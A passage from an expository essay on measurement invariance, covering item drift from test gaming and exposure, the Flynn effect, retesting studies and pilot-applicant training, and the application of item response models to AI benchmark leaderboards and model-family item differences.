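If a few items fail, the analyst can let their loadings or intercepts differ between the groups and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. The remaining items determine the difference in ability, and the model shows how far each failing item departs from what that difference predicts.

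Wicherts and Dolan did this with the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. Earlier researchers had found equal loadings for immigrant and majority children and concluded that there was little bias. Wicherts and Dolan compared 131 seven-year-olds of Moroccan or Turkish descent with 196 majority children and also tested the intercepts, which differed between the groups on three of the twelve subtests. The worst was a vocabulary test, where the gap between the groups was far larger than its loading could explain. If the other nine subtests were unbiased, bias in these three lowered the immigrant children's IQ scores by about 7 points.

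Analysts usually choose which items to free by using modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if a particular restriction were dropped. An automated alternative, the alignment method of Asparouhov and Muthén (2014), looks for a solution in which most items differ very little and a few differ a lot. According to Bratt, its developers first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if up to 20% of the parameters are not invariant, and later allowed more. Both approaches rely on most items being sound, which the answers themselves cannot guarantee.

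### Item response models and anchor items

For right-or-wrong items, testing programmes often use item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer. In the two-parameter model, that chance is

P(correct | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. Difficulty plays the part of the intercept, with the sign reversed, and discrimination plays the part of the loading.

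Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. A student with ability θ = 0 has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a student with θ = 1 has a 73% chance. If the item leaks and its difficulty falls to −1, their chances rise to 73% and 88%. This is uniform differential item functioning (DIF), because the item has become easier at every level of ability. If discrimination instead rises from 1 to 2, the DIF is non-uniform, because the chance of a correct answer rises from 73% to 88% for a student with θ = 1 but falls from 27% to 12% for a student with θ = −1. When the groups are test-takers from successive dates, either change is called item parameter drift.

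To find drift, an analyst has to put both dates on one scale. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how they do this for the Duolingo English Test. Each quarter's data determine ability only up to its zero point and unit, so a value from one quarter converts to the reference scale by

θ_ref = Aθ + B

The analyst estimates A and B from anchor items, which appear in both periods, by choosing the values that bring the anchors' curves from the two periods as close together as possible. Individual anchors can change, as long as the anchors are stable as a group.

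Some anchors will have drifted, so analysts purify the set by removing outliers. Jewsbury and colleagues fit a provisional link, remove the 10% of anchors furthest from it, and refit, up to five times. Their final link also limits the influence of any remaining outliers. The item difficulties estimated by their quarter-by-quarter method correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of a whole year's data. Both methods could still be wrong in the same way if most anchors had become easier through exposure.

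Purification can correct the estimate when a few anchors have leaked, but it can make the error larger when most have. Suppose ability has not changed, but three of ten anchors have leaked and become easier by one unit. A link through the average difficulty would credit the later students with 0.3 units of growth. The seven sound anchors lie 0.3 from that link and the three leaked ones lie 0.7 from it, so purification removes the leaked ones and the estimated growth returns to zero. If seven anchors have leaked instead, the provisional growth is 0.7 and the three sound anchors lie furthest from the link. Purification then removes the sound anchors, which raises the estimated growth to one full unit.

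### Three kinds of drift in the ten-item test

Each item in the earlier example was the sum of natural action η (the construct), a gaming term sγ and random error. The test is given twice, first when nobody has a reason to game it and later when the stakes are high. The distribution of η is the same both times.

#### Gaming raises every item alike

At the second date, let s = 1 and let gaming ability γ have an average of 1. Every item's average then rises from 0 to 1, its variance from 2 to 3, and its covariance with any other item from 1 to 2. One latent variable accounts for all of these changes with the same loadings, intercepts and error variances as before, if its average rises from 0 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 2.

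The data therefore pass the test at every level, including strict invariance. The latent variable is now η + γ, and its correlation with η has dropped from 1 to 0.71, but the analyst would conclude that ability had risen by a full standard deviation and become more varied. Invariance does not hold with respect to η itself, since a student with η = 0 now averages 1 on each item instead of 0. However, the analyst can only test invariance against the latent variable inferred from the items. A larger sample won't help because there is no misfit to detect.

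The drift is also undetectable if the items have different loadings and gaming raises each item's score in proportion to its loading.

#### Everyone gains one point on five items

Suppose instead that five of the items have been exposed, and that everyone scores one point more on each. Adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the variances or covariances, so configural and metric invariance still hold and the error variances stay equal. Only the intercepts of the exposed items shift. The average score rises by half a point, but reliability stays at 0.91 and the correlation with η within each year stays at 0.95, so you can't detect the shift from either figure.

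What the analyst concludes about growth depends on which items serve as anchors.

| | Anchored on the five unexposed items | Anchored on the five exposed items |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated growth in ability | 0 | 1 |
| Shift in the exposed items' intercepts | +1 | 0 |
| Shift in the unexposed items' intercepts | 0 | −1 |

Both columns reproduce the data exactly. In the right-hand column, ability has risen by a point, so the unexposed items should have risen by a point too. They haven't, so they appear to have become harder. Anchoring on the exposed items therefore produces an estimate of one point of growth when there was none, and wrongly identifies the five sound items as the ones that changed.

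Both versions fit equally well, and with five items on each side there is no majority to follow. The analyst needs information about the items, such as which ones had appeared in past papers or on coaching websites.

#### The gain on five items varies between students

In practice, some students will have seen more of the exposed items than others. Let the score on each of the five exposed items be η + γ + e, where e is random error, and the score on each of the other five be η + e. The covariance between two exposed items is now 2, while the covariance between any other pair of items is 1.

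No single latent variable can produce this pattern. The exposed items would need loadings of √2 to have a covariance of 2 with each other, and the unexposed items would need loadings of 1. The covariance between an exposed and an unexposed item would then be √2, or about 1.41, but it is 1. The model needs a second factor that affects only the exposed items, so configural invariance with one latent variable fails. If γ has a positive average, the exposed items' averages will also rise.

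This is the easiest of the three patterns to detect, and the analyst can also use it to identify which items to examine. The average of the five exposed items correlates with η at only 0.67, compared with 0.91 for the other five. But the reliability of the whole test is 0.93, slightly higher than before.

A second factor can have causes other than gaming. If some schools had begun to teach geometry and five of the items tested it, the same covariances would appear. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) makes the general criticism that results from the usual factor models do not explain why invariance fails.

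### Whether a valid comparison needs invariance

Researchers seldom test for invariance, and tests often fail. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) examined 929 comparisons in psychology and found that researchers had tested only 4% of them for invariance. It also reports 174 new tests, of which only 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. If valid comparisons require invariance, many published ones are in doubt.

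Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), two of the critics in Bratt's review, argue that comparing groups does not require scalar invariance. They point out that scalar invariance means that no item favours one group more than any other item does. Items can differ in this way and still have a meaningful average, just as a drug can have an average effect when it helps some patients more than others. If the items on a scale are fixed, they see no reason why the comparison should give the same result with half of them missing. They also object to removing items automatically, because an item that works differently across groups may be measuring a real part of the construct. In a study of many countries, partial invariance can mean that researchers compare Poland and Germany on one set of items and Poland and Austria on another. Robitzsch and Lüdtke extend these arguments to comparisons over time.

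Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument exposes a choice that analysts often hide, between measuring improvement on a particular test and estimating growth in ability. With five exposed items, the average of all ten gives half a point of growth, which correctly measures how much better students did on this test. Whether it is also a fair estimate of growth in ability depends on how the item differences arise. Robitzsch and Lüdtke say that, in their experience with long cognitive tests, the differences usually fall evenly on both sides of zero, so averaging over all items introduces little bias. But exposure and coaching push the affected items in one direction, which biases the average, and adding more items of the same kind won't remove that bias.

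Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, object for a different reason. They study values in international surveys and argue that much non-invariance is an arithmetic effect of answer scales with fixed ends. In a country where nearly everyone chooses 9 or 10 out of 10, answers can hardly vary, so the items correlate weakly and their loadings look different, even if people there understand the questions the same way as people elsewhere. They would rather test whether a country's score relates to other facts about the country as theory predicts. They also expect errors in individual answers to average out in national scores.

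In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. They argue, for example, that checking a score against outside variables already assumes that the score is comparable across countries. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues accept that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly but say that a biased score can still show the expected correlations. Welzel and two colleagues respond in *Against the Mainstream*, offering a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on such scales produce non-invariance.

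The point about fixed ends also applies to exams on which most students score near the maximum. The averaging argument doesn't apply, because drift does not cancel out in an average as random error does. Outside variables are useful only if the pressure to raise test scores hasn't changed them too. If a school coaches its pupils for both the national exam and the university entrance test, a high correlation between the two is weak evidence that either measures wider learning.

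Funder and Gardiner (2024) worry mainly about the rule's effect on research. Bratt quotes them as calling the "prohibitionist tone" of these discussions "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They fear that researchers who collect data in several countries will face a hurdle that those who survey only their own campus avoid. *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) similarly argues that the standards came from concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals and rarely suit comparisons of societies. A commentary on it, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a prerequisite but questions using correlations with outside indices instead.

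Bratt's data suggest that ignoring non-invariance can make little difference to results. Bratt compared simple averages of trust questions with scores from a model that allowed for non-invariance, using 546,954 respondents from 39 countries in the European Social Survey. The two were practically indistinguishable at country level, although simple averages can make the results look more certain than they are. Bratt also shows that measurements can pass an invariance test without being equivalent.

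The critics make a good case that a failed invariance test shouldn't rule out comparison, but most of them are considering groups that answer the same questions differently because of language or culture. People who adapt to a test have a reason to raise their scores and often know which items to work on. In their case, a failed invariance test is useful evidence about where the change happened, even if it doesn't settle whether the average score is still worth reporting.

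### Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

Another common check is whether a test's scores predict later results equally well for everyone. Under this standard, two applicants with the same admissions score should have the same expected marks at university, whichever group they come from. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), explain that this usually conflicts with measurement invariance. They build on Millsap (1997), who showed that when groups differ in ability, a test can satisfy both standards only in very unusual cases.

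The conflict comes from regression to the mean. Suppose a test has a reliability ρ of 0.8 in each of two groups and measures both in the same way. One group has an average ability of 70 and the other an average of 60. A score of 80 is partly luck, and the best estimate of the person's ability moves some way back towards the group average μ:

expected ability = ρ × score + (1 − ρ) × μ

Someone who scores 80 has an estimated ability of 78 if they are in the higher group and 76 if they are in the lower one. If university marks depend on ability in the same way for both groups, students in the lower group will get slightly lower marks than students in the higher group with the same test scores. Many people would conclude that the test was too generous to the lower group, although it measures both groups equally.

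To make the predictions equal, the examiners would have to subtract 2.5 points from every score in the lower group. Two students of the same ability would then have different expected scores because of their group. Borsboom and colleagues consider this unreasonable and prefer to define an unbiased test by equal measurement.

Equal measurement also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. In one example, every candidate is suitable, with an ability of either 1 or 2. A candidate at 1 has a 16% chance of failing through bad luck, and a candidate at 2 has a 2% chance. In one group 80% are at 1, and in the other 80% are at 2. The test wrongly rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second, even though any two candidates of equal ability face the same risk. In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, the share of suitable candidates accepted differed by 5 to 10 percentage points.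 Among those accepted, the share who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to successive years, so the link between scores and later results can shift even when the test has not changed how it measures ability. Suppose better teaching raises average ability from 60 to 70 and the test measures it as before. New students who score 80 now have an expected ability of 78 rather than 76, so they do better than an admissions office using the old prediction line expects.

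## Invariance studies across generations, practice and retesting

Intelligence tests provide a long record of how a measure behaves as the people who take it change. In 1984 James Flynn published an analysis of American test results showing that average IQ had risen from 1932 to 1978. Researchers now call such changes the Flynn effect. *Domain-specificity of Flynn effects in the CHC-model* (Lazaridis, 2022) puts the average gain over most of the twentieth century at about 3 IQ points per decade. The average IQ is set at 100, so at that rate an average person tested in 1990 would score about 115, or one standard deviation higher, by the standards of 1940.

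### Rising IQ scores

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined whether such gains reflected the latent variables that the tests were supposed to measure. It compared cohorts, people who took the same test in different years, on five tests. Three of the datasets were new and came from the Netherlands: the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale from 1967 to 1999, the Differential Aptitude Test from 1984 to 1995, and the RAKIT children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from studies by Must, Must and Raudik and by Teasdale and Owen.

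The researchers concluded that invariance across cohorts was untenable. Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, which is a shift in the intercept. This shift violates scalar invariance, so researchers can't simply compare the cohorts' averages.

Suppose a test has one vocabulary subtest and one puzzle subtest with equal loadings, and a later cohort gains 2 points on vocabulary and 8 on puzzles. The average gain is 5 points, but no single rise in general intelligence would produce both results. If the test had three puzzle subtests and one vocabulary subtest, the average gain would have been 6.5 points. A researcher can still say that the later cohort did better on this test, especially on puzzles, but can't treat the average as a 5-point gain in general intelligence.

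A test can have this problem and still rank people well within each year. *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories* (Fuchs, 2025) recounts the psychologist Arthur Jensen's comparison of such a test to judging height from shadows. At any one moment the taller person has the longer shadow, but a longer shadow in December than in June doesn't mean anyone has grown.

The error can go in either direction. Fuchs reports that Gonthier and Grégoire (2022) found that over half of the items on several Wechsler scales had drifted. On balance, the items had become harder for people of the same ability, so the scores understated the real gain by about 3 IQ points per decade. Dutton and Lynn reported in 2015 that French IQ scores fell between 1999 and 2008–9, but a later analysis that allowed for item drift showed a rise instead. Nordmo and colleagues (2025) concluded from Norwegian armed forces data that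 changes in the tests' properties explained changes in scores better than changes in ability did.

All of this can happen without anyone trying to raise a score. Fuchs repeats an example from Wicherts in which people got better at defining "terminate" after the film *The Terminator* came out, and worse at defining "Kremlin" after *Gremlins*. Flynn came to attribute much of the rise in IQ scores to "scientific spectacles", his term for the habit of classifying things abstractly and reasoning about hypothetical cases. People picked up this habit because modern schools and jobs rewarded it, and it also helped with IQ tests. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this would be a change in the natural action, the score people get when nothing depends on it.

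Cultural change affects different abilities differently. Lazaridis analysed 36 samples from Austria, comprising 12,459 people who took one of 12 tests between 1996 and 2018. Scores rose for comprehension and general knowledge, learning efficiency, and specialised knowledge. Scores for processing speed and for reading and writing stagnated, while results for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were mixed. Working memory declined, but that finding comes from a block-tapping test given in 2008 and 2013, a short period for inferring a trend. The pattern was still erratic when Lazaridis considered only the comparisons that passed invariance tests.

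If abilities move in different directions, a total score can rise while becoming a poorer guide to general ability. Andrzejewski and colleagues (2024), whose work Fuchs describes, found that correlations between the parts of an Austrian intelligence test had weakened. They compare this to a decathlete who trains mainly for the long jump. The athlete's total can go up for a while, but it becomes less informative about performance in the other nine events.

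### Raven's matrices from 2001 to 2024

Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices consists of 60 puzzles. Each shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the test taker chooses the piece that completes it. The puzzles contain no words, so changes in vocabulary should hardly affect results, yet scores in the United States and Britain have risen about twice as fast on this test as on others.

Fuchs compared four German-speaking samples, with a total of 1,223 people.

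| | 2001 | 2011 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 60 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| Standard deviation | 10.1 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| People tested | 275 | 320 | 340 | 288 |

Going from the configural to the strict model lowered the CFI from 0.981 to 0.978, a drop of 0.003, which is well within the usual limit of 0.01. The latent average rose by 0.61 standard deviations between 2001 and 2024, which is about 9 IQ points, or 4 per decade. Fuchs concludes that people had become better at inductive reasoning, and that greater familiarity with the items or different ways of solving them did not drive the gains.

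The finding of strict invariance covers only the harder half of the test. Fuchs had to leave out 30 of the 60 items because at least 90% of people solved them, which left too little variation to analyse. The falling standard deviation also suggests that scores were bunching near the maximum by 2024.

The result also does not rule out greater familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) argue that matrix puzzles depend on a small set of rules, and that people who have met such rules at school or elsewhere will do better without being better at reasoning in general. If knowing the rules helps with every item in proportion to its loading, the effect cannot be distinguished from a rise in ability. Familiarity that helped more with some items would be easier to detect, and Fox and Mitchum (2013) found that younger and older generations solved matrix puzzles differently and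 that scores were not invariant between them.

The 2024 volunteers may also simply have been unusually able. Fuchs recruited them mainly through flyers at public transport stops and posts on social media, including Reddit, and offered them their results but no money. The earlier samples came from a test publisher, Schuhfried, which paid participants about $9 an hour, according to Lazaridis. Fuchs matched the 2024 sample to the 2001 sample on age, sex and education, but people who volunteer to find out their IQ may still differ from people who come for the money. No invariance test would flag such a difference, because the samples would really differ in ability even if the population had not changed.

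Scores rose by 7.7 IQ points per decade from 2011 to 2018 and by 11 per decade from 2018 to 2024, but these gains are harder to interpret because the 2011 sample was the least educated and the 2018 sample the oldest. Fuchs therefore relies on the comparison between 2001 and 2024. Fuchs also cites Lazaridis's results as agreeing with these findings. On the same test, Lazaridis found no gain up to 2010 and a gain by 2017. However, Lazaridis's last two samples match Fuchs's 2011 and 2018 samples almost exactly in age range, average age and spread of ages. They are probably the same people, and if so, the agreement adds little evidence.

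### Taking the test again

Armstrong and Woodley use the same rule-learning account to explain why people score higher when they retake a test. People adapt faster through retesting than through cultural change, and they often do so deliberately when a job or a university place depends on the result.

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes cognitive ability test. They compared first results with retest results, and groups of candidates tested on the same occasion. They found no measurement bias at the first testing. At the retest, the latent variable behind the scores reflected general ability less and memory more. The retest scores were also no longer related to the later outcome that the test was meant to predict.

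Part of this could have happened without any drift. People who pass a selection test have less reason to take it again, so retakers tend to have lower average ability than other candidates. Borsboom and colleagues showed that when two groups differ in average ability, a test's predictions will usually be unequal between them even if it measures both equally well. Retakers may also be more alike in ability, which weakens any correlation with later results. But neither difference explains why the latent variable itself became more closely related to memory.

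A complete loss of prediction is a surprisingly large effect. Suppose scores on the ten-item test from earlier originally have a correlation of 0.30 with later performance, and gaming ability is unrelated to that performance. The correlation then falls to about 0.14 at s = 2, where the scores mostly measure gaming. In a sample of 200 people, a correlation that small would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. The retest scores may therefore still have predicted the criterion, but too weakly to detect.

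Other studies have had different results. Reeve, who co-wrote the 2007 study, had earlier found with Lam (2005) that several cognitive ability tests remained invariant over repeated testing even though scores rose. Hermes, Albers and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement and structural invariance of cognitive ability tests after computer-based training*, describe the literature as mixed. They also report that practice and retesting have generally left the prediction of later outcomes unchanged or improved it, which makes the loss that Lievens and colleagues found unusual.

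Hermes and colleagues' own study is far larger. The German Aerospace Center tests applicants for pilot training at major European airlines and gives them free training software at least three weeks before the test. The software imitates six of the ability tests without revealing their items, and comes with a recommendation to complete about 20 runs of each module. Applicants write down how many runs they complete and hand in the record on test day.

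Hermes and colleagues analysed 15,752 applicants who first took the tests between 2010 and 2017. Applicants reported an average of 13 to 17 runs, depending on the module. Those who reported more runs scored higher (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50), although each extra run was associated with a smaller gain than the one before. The researchers then divided the applicants into six groups by amount of training and tested for invariance across the groups. The CFI fell by 0.001 when they required equal loadings, by 0.003 when they added equal intercepts and by another 0.003 when they added equal error variances. They concluded that free training software gives applicants a fair chance to prepare without changing what the tests measure.

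### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that tests differ in how easily practice changes what they measure. Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist who studies skill learning, divides learning a task into three phases. At first, performance depends on intelligence, because people have to work out what to do. After some practice it depends more on perceptual speed, and eventually it depends on psychomotor skill, such as quick and accurate hand movements. The same test could therefore measure different abilities in a beginner and a heavily practised person.

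In Ackerman's theory, this happens only when the task is fairly simple and follows the same rules each time. The German Aerospace Center designed its tests to avoid this. In one, the applicant sees nine dials for two seconds and has to read the four with a particular colour or shape, which changes from item to item. In another, the applicant hears a string of up to 35 digits and enters digits from it in reverse order. Applicants can improve with practice, but they can't learn a fixed response.

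Hermes and colleagues tested part of this account by checking whether the loading of the perceptual speed test differed between the training groups, as it should have if practice had made the scores depend more on that ability. Allowing the loading to differ did not significantly improve the model's fit (chi-square fell by 9.96 for 5 degrees of freedom). With so many applicants, even a trivial difference can be significant, so this is good evidence that the loading was nearly the same in every group. However, the study included no simple, repetitive ability test for comparison, so it can't show that complexity kept the loading stable.

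Fleishman and Hempel studied a simpler, psychomotor task in 1954 and found that its factor structure became simpler as people practised it. Ackerman's theory predicts a shift towards perceptual speed and then psychomotor skill, which does not fit well with the shift towards memory that Lievens and colleagues found.

People can remember answers when a retest repeats the original items, and scores rise more on such retests than on parallel forms, which have different items of the same kind. The training software for pilots provides parallel practice by generating new items or drawing them at random from a large pool, so applicants can't simply memorise answers. But memory can still play a role when the items are new. Arendasy and Sommer (2017) found that people who work through a test repeatedly remember how they solved the items and what features to look for.

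The effect of practice also depends on what was holding a person back the first time. Hermes, Maier and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance*, attribute retest gains mainly to less interference from nerves or unfamiliarity and to better test-specific skills. A second attempt will probably give a more accurate score for an applicant who misunderstood the instructions the first time, but a less accurate one for an applicant who has found a shortcut that works only on this test. Most groups of retakers will include both kinds of people, so studies can easily disagree about whether retesting makes scores more or less accurate. Recent work suggests that test-specific skills account for more of the gains, but that doesn't settle which effect matters more for validity.

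### What the pilot study could detect

The pilot study was large, but only 60 of its 15,752 applicants (0.4%) reported no training at all. If the latent variable changed mainly during the first few runs, when people learn the most, almost everyone in the study would already have been through that change. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of invariance between 5 and 20 runs than of invariance between untrained and trained applicants.

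The training records may also be inaccurate. Applicants knew how much training their assessors recommended and gave them the records, so some may have exaggerated. An applicant who completed 5 runs but reported 20 would be placed in the wrong group, which would make the groups look more alike and invariance easier to find. The records also wouldn't show how much an applicant had used commercial training software. They must contain some accurate information, though, because they are clearly related to the scores.

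A more serious limitation is that the study could hardly detect a gain that affected all six trained tests. The researchers grouped applicants by their average number of runs across the six modules, and their model treats all six tests as indicators of a single latent variable, cognitive ability. If training raises all six scores roughly in proportion to their loadings, the model will simply show higher cognitive ability among people who trained more.

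The assessment did include tests without training modules, in physics, mechanical comprehension and the control of a simulated aircraft. But in the model, these tests are indicators of two other latent variables, whose averages can vary separately. The model would therefore still fit if training raised scores on only the six trained tests.

Those other tests could have helped show whether applicants who trained more were simply more able. If they were, they should usually have done better in physics and mechanics too, although hard-working applicants might also have revised their physics. But Hermes and colleagues report averages only for the whole sample, not by amount of training. On a nine-point scale with a norm of 5, applicants averaged about 5.2 on the six trained tests and 4.8 on the other four measures. We would expect this gap if training had raised scores only on the trained tests,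 but it is weak evidence because the norms came from earlier applicants, who may have prepared differently.

One measure of fit did worsen noticeably when the researchers required the latent variables to have the same spread in every group. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), which measures how far a model's predicted correlations are from those in the data, rose from 0.038 to 0.087. The researchers had set a limit of 0.08 for their starting model but judged the later steps by the CFI, which fell by only 0.004. A difference in spread is not in itself measurement bias. It could have arisen because training benefited some people more than others, or because different kinds of people chose to train more.

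The study therefore gives good evidence that extra training did not favour one of the six tests much over the others. It doesn't show how much of an applicant's higher score came from ability useful in a cockpit. Two applicants who were equally able before training could still get quite different scores if one completed 2 runs and the other 25.

The later study followed 212 licensed pilots who took five of the ability tests twice, with access to the training software before each attempt. The amount of training was related to scores at the first assessment but not at the second. The pilots improved on the retest, but those who had trained more beforehand improved less. Hermes and colleagues had expected this because people learn most in the early runs and then approach a plateau. They conclude that all candidates should get the training before their first assessment, to reduce the advantage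 of those who can pay for coaching or have taken the test before.

Frankel and Kartik's model supports this advice. In the model, the harm comes from differences in gaming ability, which should shrink if everyone gets close to the plateau. The 2019 results suggest that free access alone doesn't get everyone there. All the applicants had the same software, but three quarters trained less than the instructions recommended, and the amount of training was still related to their scores. Even if everyone did reach the plateau, the assessors would need norms from people who had trained as much, because comparing new applicants with untrained ones from earlier years would make the new applicants look more able than they were.

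## Item-level studies of AI benchmark results

Like an exam, a benchmark produces a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. Researchers have therefore begun to apply item response models and factor analysis to AI benchmarks. These methods were developed for large groups of people who took a test independently of one another, and AI models are a very different group.

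### Models as test-takers

Only a handful of models can answer the hardest items at any one time. Thousands can answer easier items, but most of these models are related, because anyone can take a model with public weights, train it a little further, merge it with another or compress it, and submit the result to a leaderboard. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out that such submissions are not independent draws from a population, and that treating them as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are.

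*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the answers of 1,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The 1,000 entries contain 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. If the entries formed 50 groups of 20 related models, and the results of related models on an item had a correlation of 0.8, they would carry about as much information as 62 independent models.

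The researchers randomly split the 1,000 models into two halves and estimated the difficulty of every question separately for each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, so the difficulties are stable for this mix of models. But relatives of the same base models end up in both halves, so the result can't show that the same questions would be hard for a new generation of models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that there is a "population" of models to sample from. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of models changes quickly. Models also differ in size, a design choice that strongly affects results on most tasks and has no counterpart among people.

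In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much these differences matter. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, and ran four common estimation tools on the simulated answers. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size gave unreliable results for individual items and for rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

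Estimates of an item's difficulty are imprecise when only a few models have answered it. Item response models express ability and difficulty in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. If twelve models each answer an item once, with an even chance of getting it right, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.58 logits, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. With 1,000 independent models, it would be about 0.06.

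Results in two other papers are more encouraging. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that twelve models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty if they span the whole range of capability. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), estimates for 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, stayed fairly stable among 122 models when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time. Both results are compatible with the simulations, where problems appeared under particular conditions. Twelve well-chosen models may give a good picture of a benchmark's overall difficulty, but one answer from each can't show whether a single item has drifted by half a logit.

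### Differences between model families

The most thorough study of differential item functioning (DIF) between models is Zheng and Yang's *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026). They asked whether a small leaderboard lead survives if the benchmark keeps only the items on which model families differ least.

Zheng and Yang used published model answers to five benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects difficult reasoning tasks, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can identify what an ambiguous word refers to. Each benchmark had answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models. Zheng and Yang assigned models to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi family by name and split the accounts that had uploaded them into two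 halves, so all of an account's models were in the same half.

Their model for the chance that model m answers item i correctly is

logit P = ηᵢₘ + bᵢ + δᵢf

Here ηᵢₘ is what the model's abilities contribute on that item, bᵢ is how easy the item is for everyone, and δᵢf is how much easier or harder it is for family f than those two terms predict. Zheng and Yang estimated η from the pattern of answers without using the family labels. They allowed up to 256 dimensions and, based on the data, used from 8 to 128. For each item, they then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest δ across families.

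A test made of the items with the smallest gaps might also contain more easy items or fewer law questions. To prevent this, Zheng and Yang sorted the items into cells by subject and easiness, kept the half of each cell with the smallest gaps, and weighted those items to restore the cell's share of the score. In a cell of 20 items, they would keep 10 and count each one twice. They chose the items using models from half of the uploaders, scored the other half's models on those items, and then swapped the halves.

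Any shorter test will reverse the order of some models with close scores by chance, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subtests with the same number of items from each cell and the same weights. The table shows how often the order reversed for pairs of models from different families and uploaders whose scores on the full test were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess, in points |
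|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

Overall rankings hardly moved. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree and disagree equally often, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between families reversed. Most pairs of models are far apart in score, and changing the items won't close a 20-point gap, but a half-point lead on a 1,000-item test is only five answers.

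On WinoGrande, a third of the near-ties reversed, but just as many reversed on random halves of the test. Without those random controls, the reversals would have looked like a large effect. WinoGrande has only 1,267 questions, so halving it probably adds a lot of noise.

In the other four benchmarks, the excess remained when Zheng and Yang matched the random subtests for how well their items separated strong from weak models, and when they changed the set of models. Its size is less certain, and ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points with another way of estimating ability. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random items, so part of the effect isn't specific to comparisons between families. The additional effect between families was 6.7 to 18.0 points.

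### Why family differences are hard to interpret

DIF between families can reflect a real difference in abilities rather than a fault in the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes item response models with several abilities, and gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Two systems could get the same total score, one by recognising people mainly by face and the other mainly by voice. Items with a blurred picture would favour the second system, and an analyst who assumed a single ability would report DIF. Removing those items would make the test worse, because the difference they show is real.

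Zheng and Yang's many dimensions should account for much of this, but they accept that some differences in capability may remain. The adjustment could also remove too much. If one developer had trained on a block of a benchmark's items, success on those items would rise together, and the statistical model could fit that rise as another ability. Zheng and Yang therefore don't present the low-DIF items as a better test or recommend dropping the rest.

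Some of the family differences are reproducible. When the researchers estimated them separately in the two halves, 31.5–38.5% of the items with the largest gaps were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The cause of these differences is unknown. Two language models compared 250 of the large-gap items with matched controls on a list of content features, and no feature passed the tests set in advance. No family gained on every benchmark.

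These results do not establish drift, because the study compares model families, each containing models from several dates, and does not compare earlier models with later ones. Certain items may have been easier for Llama models than for Qwen models since both families first appeared. Even if a developer's efforts to raise its scores caused the difference, the data would not show when. The family labels also combine architecture, training data and the habits of whoever uploaded the model.

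### How many abilities benchmarks measure

A difference between model families is easier to interpret as a real strength if benchmarks measure several distinct abilities. Factor analyses of benchmark scores nearly always find one large factor, but their results differ on the remaining factors.

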